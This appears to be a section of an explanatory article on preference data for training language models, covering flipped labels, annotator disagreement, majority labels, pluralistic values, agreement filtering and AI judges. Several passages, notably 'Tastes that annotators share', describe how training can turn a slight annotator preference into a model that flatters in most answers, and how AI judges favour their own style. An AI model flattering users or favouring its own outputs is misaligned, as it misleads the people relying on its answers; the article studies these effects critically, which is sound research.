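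The formula fails altogether when annotators' errors are correlated, or when there is no right answer.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of labeling errors directly by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some of the training pairs. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, the accuracy of reward models barely changed until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. This fits the calculation above, in which random flips at a rate below 50% shrink every lead but don't reverse any, so a reward model with enough data can still rank answers correctly.

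Flipped labels make the reward model less confident. With 30% of labels flipped, even a unanimous preference looks like a 70% preference, which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.85. On the UltraFeedback dataset, this made the reward model's predicted probabilities more accurate, because it had been overconfident. But smaller score differences also have less influence on an assistant if the developer leaves the KL penalty unchanged.

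*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones. When half the labels were random, and so roughly a quarter were wrong, an 8-billion-parameter reward model still scored 75.7% on RewardBench. When all of them were random, it scored 53.2%, about the same as guessing. Scores fell most on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

DPO is more sensitive to flipped labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained on partly flipped labels with a DPO model trained on the original ones, using a reward model as the judge. DPO's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean equal quality. Yet its accuracy at ranking pairs fell only slightly, so a small drop in ranking accuracy can accompany noticeably worse answers. The experiments on reward models measured only ranking, so they may understate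 the harm to an assistant.

If the developer knows the error rate, a modified loss can correct for it on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this version, in which $\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r)$ is the DPO loss with the label as given and $\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)$ is the loss with the label reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r, y_c)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

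At an error rate of 16%, this is about 1.24 times the ordinary loss minus 0.24 times the reversed one. The correction removes the bias, but dividing by $1 - 2\varepsilon$ magnifies the random variation, so the developer still needs the extra comparisons.

Other methods estimate which labels are wrong. The method in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives less weight to pairs that look unreliable, and its win rate was between 53% and 55% at every flip rate. This is higher than DPO's win rate on unflipped labels, so the method must do more than undo the flips. It may also reduce the effect of mistakes in the original labels, or it may keep the model from fitting the data too closely. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested flips that depended on the pair, which is more realistic than flipping at random. DPO's performance again fell quickly, while a method that learned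 to predict the flips still performed well.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that, in ordinary data, the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference made the reward model worse, and that swapping their chosen and rejected answers made it better. This suggests that many of those labels disagreed with the rest of the dataset. They weren't necessarily mistakes, since an annotator with unusual tastes would produce the same pattern.

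### Mistakes and differences of taste

To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs for which they had every annotator's label. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight. The team then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one for each pair:

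| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as style and vague prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and that most were not annotation errors. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53, and either could be better, depending on the reader.

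The first part is plausible, but the second is harder to establish. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, and almost any two answers differ in length, including pairs that an annotator labelled carelessly. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A better test would be to have the same people label the same pairs again. Someone with a stable preference for short answers would mostly repeat their choices, unlike someone who was guessing.

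### Majority labels and minority views

Taking the majority label makes sense if disagreement is random error, but it hides the minority's view if people have different tastes. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. With one label per pair, short answers win 60% of comparisons. With the majority of three labels, they win 65%. With the majority of a very large group, they win every time, and the reward model's training data no longer shows that anyone likes long answers.

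Keeping all the individual labels preserves the 60–40 split in the reward model, but not necessarily in the assistant. If the reference model writes short and long answers equally often, the best solution to the training objective has odds of

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

in favour of short ones. With $\beta = 1$ the model writes short answers 60% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it does so 98% of the time. Preference training is designed to find the answer that scores best on average, and a minority's favourite rarely does.

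Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted about as strong a preference on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. To identify disputed pairs, the team trained reward models to predict an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer. A pair is likely to be disputed if the averages are close and the spreads are wide.

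This version chose the preferred answer about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% compared with 66.3% on MultiPref). It was only somewhat better at detecting disputes. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, it identified the disputed one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model. A developer could use it to find pairs to inspect more closely, but not to remove disputed pairs automatically.

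### Learning what different groups want

Another approach is to learn separate preferences for different groups or individuals. This requires several comparisons from each person, between answers that differ in ways people care about.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that language models' answers often reflect a narrower range of values than people's preferences do. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers written to reflect different values, such as more traditional or more secular ones. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. People's choices varied widely within every country, but nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the region that the models' answers covered.

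Some of the variation among people is chance, because each person's score on a dimension comes from only about seven choices, while a model's score averages over all the prompts. This chance variation doesn't affect the more important result. When a model independently wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, so annotators who wanted one usually had no way to show it.

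The team's remedy was to ask a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They then used an AI judge to label comparisons according to one set of values at a time, and trained models on the labels. Training barely changed the models when the answers were written independently, even by 21 different models, but models trained on the deliberately varied answers beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the scores show that the models learned the judge's idea of each value, which may not be exactly what people mean by it.

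The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator took part in 26 conversations, compared with 6 in an earlier dataset built to study differences between people. With these repeated labels, researchers can distinguish a person's lasting preferences from occasional mistakes, but they can't determine from the labels alone whose preferences an assistant should follow when it must give everyone the same answer.

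### More labels per pair, or more pairs

When errors are random, a developer can spend the same money on several labels per pair or on more pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% that the formula above predicts if researchers and labelers make independent errors at the same rate.

It also suggests that labeling new pairs is usually better than adding labels to the same pair. At a 16% error rate, the majority of three labels is wrong about 7% of the time. By the measure used above, one pair with three labels is worth about 1.6 pairs with one label each. Three separate pairs use the same number of labels, are worth nearly twice as much, and cover more prompts. Extra labels on the same pair are more useful for test sets, where errors limit the score a good model can get, and for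 finding out where people disagree.

Developers can also try to reduce carelessness. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who pays attention to a share $\theta$ of pairs and labels the others at random. The error rate is $(1-\theta)/2$, and the developer needs $1/\theta^2$ times as many comparisons, so an annotator who pays attention half the time quadruples the data required.

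Their remedy is to mix in check questions with clear answers and pay a bonus for getting them right. For these questions, they use the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they examined, a reward model matched over 90% of human labels on its most confident tenth of pairs. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these check questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. But if the reward model is biased towards long answers, some of the check questions may reward annotators for sharing that bias.

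### Filtering by agreement

The simplest way to deal with disputed examples is to drop them. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a strict form of this with AI evaluators. Mistral 7B, already trained as an assistant, wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored every answer from 1 to 10, one copy for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for concision. A fourth copy subtracted up to 0.15 points for flaws. An answer counted as good if all three scores were at least 7 and as bad if all three were at most 4, provided the scores were close to one another. The team discarded everything else.

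Only 1,871 of 54,236 answers survived. The team trained Mistral on them with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses single answers marked good or bad, and tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores conversations out of 10:

| Filter | Answers kept | MT-Bench score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54,236 | 7.05 |
| One evaluator | 12,847 | 7.12 |
| Two evaluators | 5,203 | 7.22 |
| Three evaluators | 2,043 | 7.24 |
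| Three evaluators and the critic | 1,871 | 7.50 |

Training on a random 1,871 answers gave 7.10, so the filter's effect did not come only from making the set smaller. But Mistral scored 7.41 before any of this training, and only the model in the last row improved on that. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, both preferred the final model's answers to those of a model trained on 10,000 ordinary pairs, with about 50% wins and 27% losses. The final model's score for following precise instructions rose from 52.7% before training to 57.3%, but its MT-Bench maths score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. When the team repeated the process with Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score fell slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80.

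More than half the difference between the first and last rows comes from the critic, although adding it reduced the set by only 172 answers. The rule that the scores must be close should have removed very few answers, because three scores between 7 and 10 can't vary much. Yet the team reports that about 4,297 answers passed without it. These details make it hard to tell which part of the method worked.

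The three evaluators also judged different qualities, so their agreement isn't the same as annotators agreeing on a preference. The filter mainly selects answers that are good in every way or bad in every way. The results therefore fit the earlier evidence that clear contrasts make useful training data, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of removing pairs on which people disagree. Removing those pairs can discard useful data, such as a pair where one expert notices an error that the other annotators miss.

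### Tastes that annotators share

High agreement doesn't mean the labels are right. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer will agree every time and have a kappa of 1, because kappa corrects for random guessing but not for a shared habit.

Length is the best-documented example. Reward models trained on forum votes learn early that longer answers usually win, and models trained with DPO often write longer answers than before. Flattery is harder to measure because people rarely give it as a reason. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that style and sycophancy substantially influence both human and AI judgements. Yet when a language model sorted the reasons HelpSteer2's annotators gave for their choices, only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned anything sycophantic. The paper attributes these low figures to its instructions to annotators.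 That may be right, but flattery can also influence people without their noticing.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that annotators choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, and that the model flatters in half its answers before training. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model that best satisfies the training objective flatters in 88% of them. Real training stops short of that, but collecting more comparisons only makes the model's estimate of that preference more precise. A slight preference for familiar phrasing would likewise lead the model to repeat the same few phrases.

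Trained assistants produce less varied output than base models. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways a text could continue at each point. It falls as any answer gets longer, because the earlier words limit what can follow, but alignment training reduces it sharply from the first few words. Yang also found that switching between a base model and its aligned version while writing balanced variety and quality better than using either alone, so the base model evidently still has variety that the aligned one has lost.

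This comparison covers all of alignment training, and SFT on one teacher's answers can also narrow a model. The similar values of the 21 models in the five-country survey could likewise have more than one cause. Annotators' shared tastes are a likely cause of the narrowing, but neither study separates their effect from those of other causes. Less variety isn't always a fault, since a question with one right answer should get that answer every time.

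### AI judges compared with people

AI judges agree with one another much more than people do. Jin and colleagues had six language models judge the same 300 pairs as their three PhD students:

| Who labelled the pairs | Range of agreement | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 77% to 80% | 78% |
| A person and an AI judge | 74% to 90% | 83% |
| Two AI judges | 90% to 96% | 93% |

On average, a person agreed with an AI judge more often than with another person. AI judges don't get tired, and they may be closer to average taste than any individual is. But they also learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes. If everyone's errors were independent, we would expect about 85% agreement between people and AI judges, based on the first and last rows. The actual figure was 83%, which is weak evidence that the AI judges share errors, although 300 pairs are too few to be sure.

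The same pattern appears outside preference data. In the 14 studies covered by *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, AI models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and less well on tasks where people disagreed more. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), the best model agreed with human annotators 79.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 79.2% of the time. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) combined AI comparisons of search results with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The resulting scores matched people's average grades about as closely as a second group of people did.

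An AI judge can replace an ordinary annotator on many tasks, but it has its own biases. The order of the answers may affect its choice, so Jin and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Wang and colleagues note in their HelpSteer3 paper that GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to write like it, more highly. A developer who uses such a judge to train a similar model could reinforce phrasing that the judge and the model already share.

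AI judges also pick clear winners when people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's disputed pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. On vague prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A model trained on this judge's labels would learn not to ask such questions, even though many people would prefer them.

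Using several AI judges helps only if their biases differ. When Yao and colleagues replaced their Qwen evaluators with a Llama or GPT model, about a quarter of the selected answers changed, but the trained model's MT-Bench score stayed within 0.05 points. The method may be robust to the choice of judge, or the judges may share the biases that matter most. Finding out which would require labels from people with the time and knowledge to check the answers.
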